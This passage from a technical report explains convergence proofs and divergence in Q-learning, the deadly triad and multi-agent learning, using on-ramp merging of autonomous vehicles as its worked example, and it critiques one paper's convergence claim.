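Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card in the deck records one step of experience as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, with the newest card on top. To play an action in some state, the player searches down the deck for a card that matches both, then tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $\alpha$, the step size of that card. On heads, the player collects the reward and moves to the next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching downwards. A player who reaches the bottom receives the initial guess.

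The entries of the Q-table equal the best achievable values in this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real problem, so the entries approach the real Q-values.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a different proof, which shows more directly why a table works. Imagine replacing every entry at once with the exact average of its target, an operation called the Bellman update:

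$$(TQ)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose that no entry is wrong by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. The highest entry in each possible next state is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ as well. Averaging over the next states cannot increase this error, and the discount factor multiplies it by $\gamma$. After the update, no entry is wrong by more than $\gamma\varepsilon$:

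$$\max_{s,a}\left|TQ(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\right|\le\gamma\,\max_{s,a}\left|Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\right|$$

Mathematicians call such an operation a *contraction*. However wrong the initial table is, repeating a contraction leads to the same single solution.

In the toy merge, suppose the entry for merging is already correct at 7.8 but the entry for waiting starts at 20. Bellman updates change it to 17, 14.3, 11.87, 9.68, 7.71 and finally 6.02. Each update cuts the error by at least a tenth. A car that followed the higher entry would wait during the first few updates and start merging once the entry for waiting fell below 7.8. A discount factor closer to 1 can make this much slower. With the 0.99 that Lin and colleagues used for their ramp, halving the largest error can take 69 updates of the whole table.

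Unlike this ideal, Q-learning updates one entry at a time and uses a single random outcome instead of an average. Tsitsiklis accounts for both differences by showing that the errors fall within a series of shrinking bounds. Once all errors are within one bound, the falling step sizes average out the randomness, and after enough visits to every entry, all errors are within a smaller bound. Each bound is the previous one multiplied by a factor slightly above $\gamma$ but still below 1. If the algorithm stopped visiting an entry, that entry would keep its error, which could then affect the targets of other entries.

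Tsitsiklis also relaxed two conditions. Rewards need only have finite variance, and the choice of what to try next may depend on past experience, which Tsitsiklis says the earlier proof had implicitly ruled out. The second change matters for a merging vehicle because its exploration usually follows its current Q-values.

### From table entries to shared weights

A realistic merge has far too many combinations of states and actions for a table. Bouton and colleagues' policy received at least eleven numbers and had seven actions. If a table divided each number into just ten ranges, it would have 700 billion entries. Their three million training examples could have covered at most one entry in 230,000, and the theorem requires every entry to be visited infinitely often. Their network has only about 3,100 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

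Because the weights are shared, the network can give a sensible value to a gap it has never seen. This ability, called *generalisation*, is the reason for using a network. But the theorem no longer applies, and Watkins and Dayan themselves noted that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a look-up table.

An example with a single weight shows what can go wrong. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published it in 1997, and van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) retell it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. It has two states and no choice of action. In merging terms, a car moves from a ramp state, with estimated value $w$, to a merge-point state, with estimated value $2w$. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero and $w=0$ is exactly right.

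Now suppose the algorithm updates only the ramp state. The target is the discounted value of the merge-point state, $2\gamma w$, and the present estimate is $w$, so the update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(2\gamma w-w)=\left[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\right]w$$

If $\gamma$ is above one half, every update moves $w$ further from zero. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so $w$ grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates even though no reward arrives.

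The Bellman update is still a contraction here, but storing its result causes a problem. If $w=1$, the largest error is 2, at the merge point, and the target for the ramp state is 1.98, which is smaller. To raise the ramp state's value from 1 to 1.98, the algorithm must raise $w$ to 1.98, which also raises the merge-point state's value from 2 to 3.96. The ramp state's target therefore rises faster than its estimate, whereas in a table the target would have stayed at 1.98.

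### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. Function approximation means computing values from shared parameters, such as the weight $w$ that both states use here. Bootstrapping means updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, here $2\gamma w$. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. This example is off-policy because the algorithm never updates the merge-point state, although a car that reaches it would spend time there.

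Removing any one of the three stops the growth in this example. In the table below, $w$ starts at 1 and a car at the merge point stays there, as in a similar example in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

| What the algorithm does | Ramp value after 100 updates | Merge-point value after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Combines all three parts | About 11,500 | About 23,000 |
| Stores the two values separately | 1.98 | 2 |
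| Uses the rewards actually received as the target | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
| Updates the states as often as a car visits them | 0.74, still falling | 1.48, still falling |

When each state has its own value, the ramp state's value settles at 1.98, which is stable but wrong. The merge-point state never receives an update, so its initial error persists and feeds into the ramp state's target. This is why the tabular theorem requires visits to every entry. Q-learning with a table bootstraps and learns off-policy, so these two parts of the triad together need not cause divergence.

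Without bootstrapping, the target is the sum of the rewards the car actually received. That sum is zero, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9. But the algorithm can't compute the target until the episode ends, and the total reward varies a lot from one merge attempt to the next.

When the algorithm updates each state as often as a car visits it, updates at the merge point offset the growth in $w$ caused by updates at the ramp. Each merge-point update multiplies $w$ by 0.996, and it takes 24 of them to undo one ramp update. A car that stays at the merge point produces enough of these updates. If the algorithm updated both states equally often, $w$ would still grow at this discount factor.

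Deep Q-learning combines all three parts, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. It uses a neural network, computes its targets partly from the network's own estimates, and trains on replayed actions from older policies. DDPG and SAC do the same. PPO trains on recent driving, so it largely avoids the off-policy part.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a target network only slows the divergence in the two-state example. If the algorithm refreshes the target network every 500 updates, as Wang and Chan proposed, $w$ settles at 1.98 times the copied weight between refreshes. It therefore nearly doubles every 500 updates and grows more than 900-fold in 5,000. But *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) mentions a variant of Q-learning that combines a target network with truncation and is provably stable, though only for linear function approximation.

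### Divergence without a neural network

Divergence can occur without a neural network. The two-state example is linear, meaning that the estimated value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The best-known case of divergence, which Baird (1995) published in *Residual Algorithms* 18 years before the first deep Q-network, is also linear. Baird's example is small too, and it updates all states equally often, which a car following the policy would not do.

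Some algorithms are guaranteed to converge even without a table. If the policy stays fixed, the data come from following it and the values are linear in the weights, the standard algorithm, TD(0) (for *temporal difference*), provably converges. This is the algorithm that updates $w$ in the example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the absence of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning, which is too broad as a general statement.

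Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, sets out the reason. The average update has the form

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha(Aw-b)$$

where $w$ now stands for the whole list of weights. The vector $b$ depends on the rewards, and the matrix $A$ depends on the features and on how often the algorithm updates each state. When those frequencies match the visits under the policy, $A$ is positive definite. This means that the average update always has a component towards the solution $A^{-1}b$, so with small enough steps the distance to it shrinks. In the two-state example, $A$ is a single number. It is positive only if the merge-point state receives more than 24.5 updates for each update of the ramp state.

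This result covers policy evaluation, which means estimating how good a given policy is. A car that learns to merge also changes its policy, which weakens the guarantee. Gordon studied SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the vehicle takes next instead of the highest-valued one. He kept the policy fixed within each episode and let it change between episodes. For any one policy the weights move towards one solution, but a new policy has a different solution, so the weights can keep moving between solutions indefinitely. There are only finitely many policies to consider, so their solutions lie in a bounded region, and Gordon proved that the weights also end up in a bounded region.

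SARSA(0) with linear values can therefore oscillate within a bounded region but not diverge, while Q-learning with linear values can diverge. Gordon admits that the region may be so large that the bound has little practical use. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the Q-values inside the region are any good. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* points to simple problems in which algorithms of this kind either diverge or swing between the best and worst possible policies, even with unlimited training and slowly falling step sizes.

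Baird proposed a remedy, the residual algorithm. The ordinary update treats the target as a fixed number, although the target also depends on the weights. A residual algorithm takes that dependence into account and moves the weights so that the gap between estimate and target closes. In its simplest form, applied to the two-state example, this gives

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha(2\gamma-1)^2w$$

Each update now multiplies $w$ by about 0.904, so $w$ shrinks to zero. Later *gradient TD* methods also prevent divergence on Baird's own example, but they converge slowly there, a problem Yao (2023) addresses in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that practitioners had not widely adopted such remedies and that most did not extend to nonlinear functions such as neural networks.

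### How often did deep Q-learning diverge in practice?

Deep Q-networks (DQN) learned to play many Atari games despite combining all three parts of the triad. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues tried to find out why by training DQN variants on 57 Atari games. They tested 336 combinations of settings per game and ran each combination three times, for more than 57,000 runs in total.

They measured stability by checking whether the estimated Q-values stayed within the possible range. They limited the reward at each step to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, in size. They called any larger estimate *soft divergence*.

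No run diverged far enough to overflow the computer's number format, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61 per cent of runs with plain Q-learning, in which the network in training supplies its own targets. When a separate copy chose the next action but the network in training still estimated its value, the rate was 33 per cent. Runs that took the values from a slowly updated target network were the most stable, and Double DQN soft-diverged in only about 10 per cent. Both correcting the upward bias of the maximum and using the target network therefore helped.

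Estimates often shot up to over a million and then came back below 100. In a modified version of the two-state example, where the values are $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$ and the algorithm also learns $u$, the values also grow and then return to zero. The added weight allows the two values to move apart to some extent. A neural network has thousands of weights, so something similar may happen there, but van Hasselt and colleagues did not prove that it does.

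They also varied each part of the triad:

- *Bootstrapping.* A target can add up the real rewards of several steps before it relies on an estimate. With plain Q-learning, 94 per cent of runs soft-diverged with one-step targets and 21 per cent with ten-step targets.
- *Off-policy learning.* Prioritised replay, which Bouton and colleagues used, can make the training data more off-policy. The strongest prioritisation raised the rate from 52 to 77 per cent for plain Q-learning, and from 2 to 23 per cent for Double DQN.
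- *Function approximation.* Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. With plain Q-learning the opposite happened, with 53 per cent for small networks and 67 per cent for larger ones. The larger networks still played better.

Longer targets reduce the risk but do not remove it. In the two-state example with only the ramp state updated, a ten-step target would still be $2\times0.99^{10}w$, or about $1.81w$, so $w$ would keep growing. It would shrink only if the target reached at least 69 steps ahead.

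The percentages are a poor guide to how often a typical training run fails, because they pool settings that van Hasselt and colleagues chose to vary stability, including some that few practitioners would use. The runs, at about 20 million frames each, were also too short to reach top scores. The tests used 2018 networks on Atari games, which differ from a vehicle merge in many ways.

The same check would be easy to apply to merging. Under Bouton and colleagues' reward of 1 for a merge and −1 for a collision, every true Q-value lies between −1 and 1. Anyone training such a policy could log the largest Q-value and see at once whether the estimates had become impossible, which a reward curve alone doesn't show.

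### Why one update can make other values worse

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, separated the three influences mathematically. For small steps, one average update changes the list of all Q-values approximately as follows:

$$Q_{\text{new}}\approx Q+\alpha K D\,(TQ-Q)$$

The difference $TQ-Q$ is the Bellman update's correction to the Q-values, and it includes the bootstrapping. The diagonal matrix $D$ holds each state-action pair's share of the training data. The matrix $K$ describes generalisation, or how much a correction to one Q-value changes each of the others. With a table, $K$ is diagonal, so a correction changes only its own entry.

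For the two states with values $w$ and $2w$, the matrices are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The 2 in the lower left corner of $K$ means a correction to the ramp state moves the merge-point state's value twice as far as the ramp state's own. The 0 in the lower right corner of $D$ means no data from the merge-point state corrects that state's value.

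Achiam and colleagues derived a condition under which such updates are still a contraction when $K$ stays constant, as it does with linear values. If all states and actions are equally common in the data and the discount factor is 0.99, the combined influence of all other Q-values on any one Q-value must be at most 1/199 of that value's influence on itself. A network that met this condition would behave almost like a table, losing most of its ability to generalise, which is its main advantage. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so training that violates it does not necessarily diverge.

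Their analysis also suggests why Q-learning may fail to converge with a real network. The step size may be too large, so that updates overshoot or no longer follow the approximation. The network may generalise too strongly. Or the data may hardly cover some actions, so the network sets their Q-values almost entirely by generalising from other actions.

Strong generalisation and missing data can reinforce each other. Once a merging policy becomes cautious, it seldom accelerates hard towards a closing gap, so its replay memory may contain few examples of that action. If updates to other actions raise that action's Q-value, there is little data to bring it down. The maximum in the target then selects the inflated value, which raises the values of earlier states on the ramp. Generalisation from those states can inflate the original value further. This is the same loop as in the two-state example,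 with a rarely tried action in place of the merge-point state.

Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm, PreQN, that adjusts each update to cancel the generalisation among the examples in a batch. On simulated robot tasks, it learned stably without a target network and performed about as well as established methods, but it ran more than 50 per cent slower than their version of SAC. It still diverged occasionally when the network used rectified linear units, a very common activation function. Lowering the step size stopped the divergence but clearly reduced performance.

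In 2019, the researchers knew of no convergence guarantee for deep Q-learning in its standard form, but they cited some results for fitted Q-iteration, a closely related algorithm, with deep networks.

### Stable values and poor policies

A car can still drive well when its Q-values diverge, because it only compares the Q-values of its available actions. If the entries of the toy merge were 107.8 and 106.02 instead of 7.8 and 6.02, both would be badly wrong, but the car would still merge. Van Hasselt and colleagues found reasonably good play in some plain Q-learning runs with estimates of around 1,000. Overall, though, runs with impossible Q-values scored worse.

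Conversely, a network can settle on stable values that lead to a poor policy. Wang and Chan's single-peaked formula for Q-values gives an example. Suppose that holding speed is certain to cause a collision, worth −100, while braking and accelerating are each worth 7.8. If the three actions are equally common in the data, the closest fit gives all of them a value of about −28. Training can converge stably to that fit, even though its values don't distinguish the action that causes a collision from the two safe ones.

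Poor exploration can have the same effect. Bouton and colleagues trained a policy only in dense traffic, and it never merged, although its Q-values could have been stable and even accurate for that policy. The tabular theorem rules this out because it requires the algorithm to keep trying every action in every state, including merging into heavy traffic, until it has learned the value of each.

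## Do newer convergence proofs cover the algorithms used for merging?

Since 2021, several groups have proved that versions of Q-learning with function approximation converge, or at least that their errors stay within a bound. Each proof applies only to a modified algorithm or a restricted problem. None of the proofs described here covers DQN, DDPG, SAC or PPO as the merging studies used them.

### Slow targets and a penalty on large weights

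The simplest proofs keep the values linear in the weights, as in the two-state example with its values $w$ and $2w$. Suppose the algorithm updates both states equally often, all rewards are zero, and a car at the merge point stays there. A target network with weight $\theta$ stays fixed while the algorithm fits $w$ to its targets. Both targets are $2\gamma\theta$, and the closest fit is

$$w=\frac{6}{5}\gamma\theta$$

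With $\gamma=0.99$, each refresh of the target network multiplies the weight by 1.19, so it still grows without limit.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, added ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights that resembles the weight decay common in deep learning. With a penalty of strength $\eta$, the fit becomes

$$w=\frac{3\gamma\theta}{2.5+\eta}$$

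If $\eta$ is above 0.47, every refresh shrinks the weight towards its true value of zero. Their algorithm also updates the target network more and more slowly relative to the main weights, and cuts its weights back if they exceed a fixed size.

With these changes, Zhang and colleagues proved that linear Q-learning converges with probability 1 to a single solution of the penalised problem. The policy that collects the data may change during learning, as it does in a merging run, and it need not resemble the policy being learned. Many earlier proofs required a fixed data-collecting policy close to the learned one. The theorem still holds only if there are finitely many states and actions, the data-collecting policies keep visiting all of them, and the features are small relative to the penalty.

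The penalty also changes the Q-values that are learned. In the toy merge, if the car tries both actions equally often and $\eta$ is 0.2, a table trained with the penalty settles at 5.57 for merging and 2.87 for waiting, instead of the true 7.8 and 6.02. The penalty multiplies every target by 0.71, which has the same effect as shrinking the rewards and lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.64. In *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) object that the method in effect solves a different problem with a much smaller discount factor, and so misses the true Q-values even with a table.

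In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Baird's example, their algorithm converged even without the penalty, while ordinary Q-learning diverged even with a mild one. They left open when the penalty can be zero, but the two-state calculation shows that it sometimes has to be positive.

### Limiting the targets instead

Chen and colleagues keep the original discount factor and limit the size of the targets. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true Q-value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the algorithm cuts any larger estimate back to that limit before using it in a target. It holds the target network fixed for $K$ updates, copies the new weights into it, and repeats this $T$ times. They proved that the expected largest error in the Q-values is at most the sum of four terms:

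- the initial error multiplied by $\gamma^T$
- a bias that remains because each fit stops after $K$ updates
- an error from random outcomes, which a smaller step size reduces
- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{approx}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{approx}}$ is the largest error the features can make in representing a Bellman update.

More data and smaller steps can make the first three terms as small as desired. The last term remains, and a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the features' error by 100.

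In the two-state example, truncation stops the growth but leaves a large error. Starting from $w=1$, the weight grows until the limit of 100 takes effect and then settles at 59.4. The estimated values are then 59.4 and, after truncation, 100, although both true values are zero. The last term of the bound is 3,960 here, so the bound says less than the truncation itself, which already keeps every estimate within 100. (The theorem also requires data from one continuous drive, which this example doesn't have.)

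The bound also implies very long training. Suppose someone used the 32 outputs of the last hidden layer in Bouton and colleagues' network as fixed features, with separate weights for each of the seven actions, making 224 features in total. With their discount factor of 0.95, the largest step size the theorem allows is below one ten-millionth. Halving the bias term then takes at least 3.6 billion updates between refreshes, over a thousand times the number of examples in their whole training run. Real training can be much faster than a worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

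### How often should the target network change?

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, analysed target updates without the truncation or penalty that Zhang's and Chen's groups added to the usual algorithm. The analysis mainly covers a version that uses exact averages instead of random samples. Each update multiplies the error in the weights by a matrix that depends on which action currently has the highest value in each state. Lee's condition is that no sequence of these matrices makes the error grow in the long run.

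If the condition holds in the limiting case where every fit runs to completion, learning converges to an exact limit if the refreshes are far enough apart. It also converges with soft updates, like those of Lin and colleagues, if the algorithm blends in a small enough share of the new weights each time. The limit is the projected Bellman solution, where updating the values and refitting the features changes nothing. This solution can differ from the true Q-values if the features cannot represent them.

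The two-state example fails this condition, since its error grows by a factor of 1.19 per refresh. Checking the condition directly for a real merge would require knowing the probabilities of all traffic movements and computing a matrix for every possible policy. Even ten states and seven actions give 282 million policies.

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, studied how often to refresh the target, but only for Q-learning that stores its values in a table. Early in training, the estimates are so far from the truth that even a rough fit improves them. Later, the same fitting error can undo the progress, so each fit needs more updates. They proved that a constant refresh period is less efficient than one that grows by a factor of about $\gamma^{-2/3}$ each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the period would double about every 103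 refreshes. Wang and Chan proposed a constant period of 500 iterations.

When they tested DQN on a simulated lunar lander, training sometimes failed completely with short constant periods and was slow but successful with long ones. Growing periods made training steadier. This is a reason to try the schedule with a merging network, but the proof still doesn't cover such a network. The number of samples the theorem requires is proportional to $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the smallest probability of visiting any state-action pair. For the 700-billion-entry table that a coarse version of Bouton and colleagues' merge would need, $1/\xi^2$ is at least $4.9\times10^{23}$.

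### Error bounds for neural networks

Neural networks have error bounds too, provided that the training is idealised. In the approach that Fan and colleagues introduced in 2020, each round fixes the targets, finds the network that fits them with the smallest squared error, and uses that network for the next round's targets. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, extended this analysis to data from successive moments of a drive, which are not independent. If each round uses $n$ records and there are $K$ rounds, their bound has the form

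$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,n^{-\frac{s}{2s+2d}}+\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ depends on the number of actions and on how well the data cover the situations that matter. The number $s$ measures how smooth the Bellman updates are, and $d$ measures how many underlying variables they depend on. The error is the average difference between the best possible Q-values and those of the learned policy, so the bound concerns how well the policy performs.

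With independent data, the exponent would be $s/(2s+d)$. The table shows how much more data each round needs to halve the first term of the bound.

| Underlying variables $d$ | Smoothness $s$ | Independent data | Dependent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 times | 32 times |
| 5 | 1 | 128 times | 4,096 times |
| 11 | 1 | 8,192 times | 16.8 million times |

A merging network may have eleven inputs, but if its values depend on only a few combinations of them, such as the time until a gap closes, the top row may be a closer match. No merging study in this report has measured $d$ or $s$.

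The bound assumes that each round finds the best-fitting network. DQN takes only a few hundred or thousand small gradient steps between refreshes, and gradient descent on a neural network may never find the best fit. Zhang and colleagues say that solving such nested problems exactly takes a lot of computation and is sometimes infeasible.

Halgryn and colleagues also assume a fixed data-collecting policy, but warn that in practice the policy changes during training, which shifts the data. Their theory covers replay samples that keep the original order and contain no duplicates, whereas DQN usually draws records at random and can draw the same one twice. Bouton and colleagues' prioritised replay departs further from the sampling covered by the theory.

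Other proofs for neural Q-learning rely on a "negative drift" condition, which keeps the average update moving towards the solution. Chen and colleagues call this condition highly artificial and say it cannot hold unless the discount factor is extremely small, but the merging studies use factors such as 0.95 and 0.99.

### Can the network represent the values?

*Realizability* is the assumption that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true Q-values, $Q^*$. It does not guarantee convergence, because Q-learning can diverge in the two-state example even though $w=0$ gives the true values exactly.

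The example lacks *Bellman completeness*, the stronger property that the Bellman update of any function in the class stays in the class. If the current values of the ramp and merge-point states are $w$ and $2w$, the update gives $2\gamma w$ for both. No single weight can represent two equal non-zero values, because the merge-point value is always double the ramp value. Each fit therefore introduces an error, which carries into the next target.

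Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes neither property, and its last term accounts for the resulting error. Halgryn and colleagues require a version of completeness in which the Bellman update of every network in the class is a smooth function, or a chain of smooth functions, that networks can approximate closely. A merge may violate this requirement because, under Bouton and colleagues' driver model, a few centimetres can decide whether a driver yields, and the value of accelerating may then jump from nearly 1 to nearly −1.

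Halgryn and colleagues also assume that the random part of the target has the same distribution in every state. In merging, the randomness depends on the state, because the outcome of the next step is almost certain on an empty road but may be a merge or a collision beside a closing gap.

### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Proofs for policy-gradient methods such as PPO often show that the method converges to a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero, but that point need not be the best policy. Suppose slowing down and entering behind another car gives a reward of 5, speeding up and entering ahead of it gives 8, and holding speed causes a collision. If the policy is to slow down, every small change towards speeding up lowers the reward, so the gradient doesn't lead to the better manoeuvre.

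The same limitation affects Greedy-GQ, a variant of Q-learning that follows the gradient of an error measure. Greedy-GQ converges to a stationary point without a negative-drift condition, but Chen and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee how close its values are to the optimal ones.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a stronger result for a restricted case. If the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, the algorithm knows the exact gradient, and episodes can start in any state, then gradient ascent does approach the best policy. The approach can be very slow. In the toy merge, let $p$ be the probability that the car merges at each decision. Its expected total reward is

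$$J(p)=\frac{8.8p-1}{0.1+0.9p}$$

which rises from −10 for a car that never merges to 7.8 for one that merges at once. PPO usually adjusts a score $z$ with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the slope of the reward with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=\frac{1.78\,p(1-p)}{(0.1+0.9p)^2}$$

The slope is 4.4 at $p=0.1$ but only 0.00018 at $p=10^{-6}$, even though the policy there is almost the worst possible. With a step size of 0.1, exact gradient ascent would need about 56,000 steps to escape. A real algorithm has to estimate the slope from merge attempts, and this car makes one per million decisions, or one in nearly six days of simulated driving at two decisions a second. On a training curve, the policy would appear to have converged.

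In an actor-critic method such as DDPG or SAC, the actor also depends on the critic, so a proof has to account for both networks at once. Liu, Cai, Yang and Wang proved in 2019 that a version of PPO with neural networks approaches the best policy. But their version penalises large policy changes instead of clipping them, and its two-layer networks are so wide that they behave almost linearly during training. The proof therefore doesn't apply directly to Yin and colleagues' clipped PPO.

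### How far a merge is from the assumptions

Positions and speeds are continuous, so a merge has infinitely many states. Chen and colleagues say their result extends to continuous states, and Halgryn and colleagues assume them from the start, but no general theorem can promise fast learning there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a lower bound that applies to every possible algorithm. In the worst case, the work grows at least as fast as

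$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s+d_c}$$

for an error of $\varepsilon$, with $d_s$ continuous state variables and $d_c$ continuous controls. Lin and colleagues' merge has eleven numbers in the state and one acceleration, so the exponent is 23, and halving the error multiplies the minimum work by 8.4 million. An actual merge may be far easier than the worst case. But a proof of fast learning has to assume some helpful structure, such as Halgryn and colleagues' small number of underlying variables, and someone would have to show that merging has it.

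Another problem is that drivers' intentions are hidden. The theorems for Q-learning assume that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. A state with only current positions and speeds doesn't meet this assumption, because it leaves out whether a driver means to yield. Adding a memory or a belief about each driver can fix this, but only if the addition captures everything relevant from the past.

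Exploration is also limited. Towards the end of Bouton and colleagues' training, 1 per cent of actions are chosen at random from seven options. If a better merge required four particular actions in a row, none of which the policy would otherwise select, the chance of random exploration producing that sequence would be about one in 240 billion. Rawat and Rust describe a conflict between exploring as much as the theorem requires and acting well, since a policy that explores that much keeps taking actions estimated to be worse.

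Finally, training stops after finite time, and the usual measurements don't show how much error remains. Rawat and Rust give the example of adding the same amount to every true value. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that are all 10 too high violate the Bellman equation by only 0.1. This shift doesn't change the car's choices, but errors that differ between actions can change them. In a separate survey, Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

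Guarantees therefore exist for restricted versions of these algorithms, including those that store values in a table, those that use linear value functions with added safeguards, and those whose neural networks fit each set of targets perfectly. These guarantees do not cover the networks that researchers train for merging.

### A claim that eleven networks converge

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, June 2026) passes over this gap in one sentence. The paper trains up to eleven deep Q-networks for highway tasks that include on-ramp merging. One network chooses whether to go faster, go slower, hold speed or change lane. The others choose among two or three of these actions, and take over when a safe-distance rule rejects an earlier choice. Yan and colleagues write that because the networks are trained independently, each one inherits "the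 standard convergence behavior of Q-learning", "provided sufficient data".

The standard theorem applies to a table, but these networks take 29 mostly continuous numbers as input. Even if a table split each number into only two ranges, it would need 2.1 billion entries to cover the four actions. Training runs for 500,000 steps, so it could visit at most about one in 4,300 of those entries.

More data would increase the number of visits but would not remove the other differences. Yan and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.0001 instead of shrinking step sizes, and their safe-distance rule blocks some actions that the theorem requires the algorithm to keep trying. The main network stores a record only when its chosen action passes the rule, so it never learns from the outcome of a rejected one. But its targets take the maximum over all four actions, including those the rule would reject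 in the next state. The network can estimate the values of those actions only by generalising from the records it stores, so the estimates can become too high.

The networks also depend on each other for data, even though each has its own weights. A backup network receives a record only when it takes control, which depends on what the other networks chose, so its data change as they learn. Its targets also assume that it will choose the next action from its own short list, although the main network may be back in control by then. Each network is therefore solving a problem in which it always stays in control, and even if every network converged, that would not show that the combined system finds the best policy.

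To support the claim, Yan and colleagues could replace the networks with tables, let the step sizes shrink, and leave the rejected actions out of the targets. Each table would then converge for its own restricted problem if training kept visiting every allowed action in every state. For the neural networks, they would need a new proof that covers the shared weights, the changing data and the switching between networks, and their paper does not give one.

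## What happens to convergence when the other vehicles react or learn?

The proofs for a single learner assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same probabilities for what happens next. This assumption can hold even if other drivers respond to the ego vehicle. A simulated car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model brakes when the ego vehicle cuts in, but the model's formula never changes, so the ego vehicle faces the same problem throughout training. This is still true if drivers have traits the ego vehicle cannot observe, such as their willingness to yield, although the problem is then only partly observable.

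Zhang, Ren and Li (2021) show in *Gradient play in stochastic games* that one vehicle can average over the actions of all the others and treat the result as an ordinary Markov decision process, but only while the others keep their policies fixed. Each time another car learns and updates its policy, the ego vehicle faces a new process. Old data then become misleading, because the other cars may no longer react to the ego vehicle as they did when the data were recorded. This is a problem for DQN, DDPG and SAC, which all learn from a replay memory.

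### Two cars that never settle

A *Markov game* extends the decision process to several vehicles. In state $s$, each vehicle $i$ picks its own action $a_i$, and the next state depends on all the actions together. Each vehicle has its own reward, and $J_i$ is its expected discounted total. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$ from which no single vehicle gains by changing only its own:

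$$J_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\ge J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every vehicle } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other vehicles.

Suppose a ramp car and a main-road car are about to reach the merge point together. Each first picks a low or a high speed, and then one of them has to brake. By convention, the ramp car brakes if the speeds match and the main-road car brakes if they differ. A car that brakes loses 1. If neither brakes, they collide and each loses 10. The convention is arbitrary, but neither car gains by breaking it. The car due to brake would lose 10 instead of 1 by not braking, and the other would lose 1 instead of nothing by braking. The ramp car therefore does better when the speeds differ, and the main-road car does better when they match.

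Let the ramp car pick the high speed with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and the main-road car with probability $\tfrac12+y$. Ignoring discounting, their expected totals are

$$J_{\text{ramp}}=-\tfrac12-2xy,\qquad J_{\text{main}}=-\tfrac12+2xy$$

If both cars follow their own gradients at the same time with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x\leftarrow x-2\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+2\eta x$$

If the main-road car never learns and picks the high speed 60 per cent of the time, the ramp car learns to always pick the low speed, and its policy then stops changing. If both cars learn, their policies circle the equilibrium at $x=y=0$, and each update multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+4\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.05$, a lap takes about 63 updates and ends 37 per cent further out than it began. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it. Once the probabilities reach 0 and 1, they keep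 swinging between those limits.

No collision ever happens in this game, so a failure to converge is not dangerous in itself.

### Cycles with continuous controls

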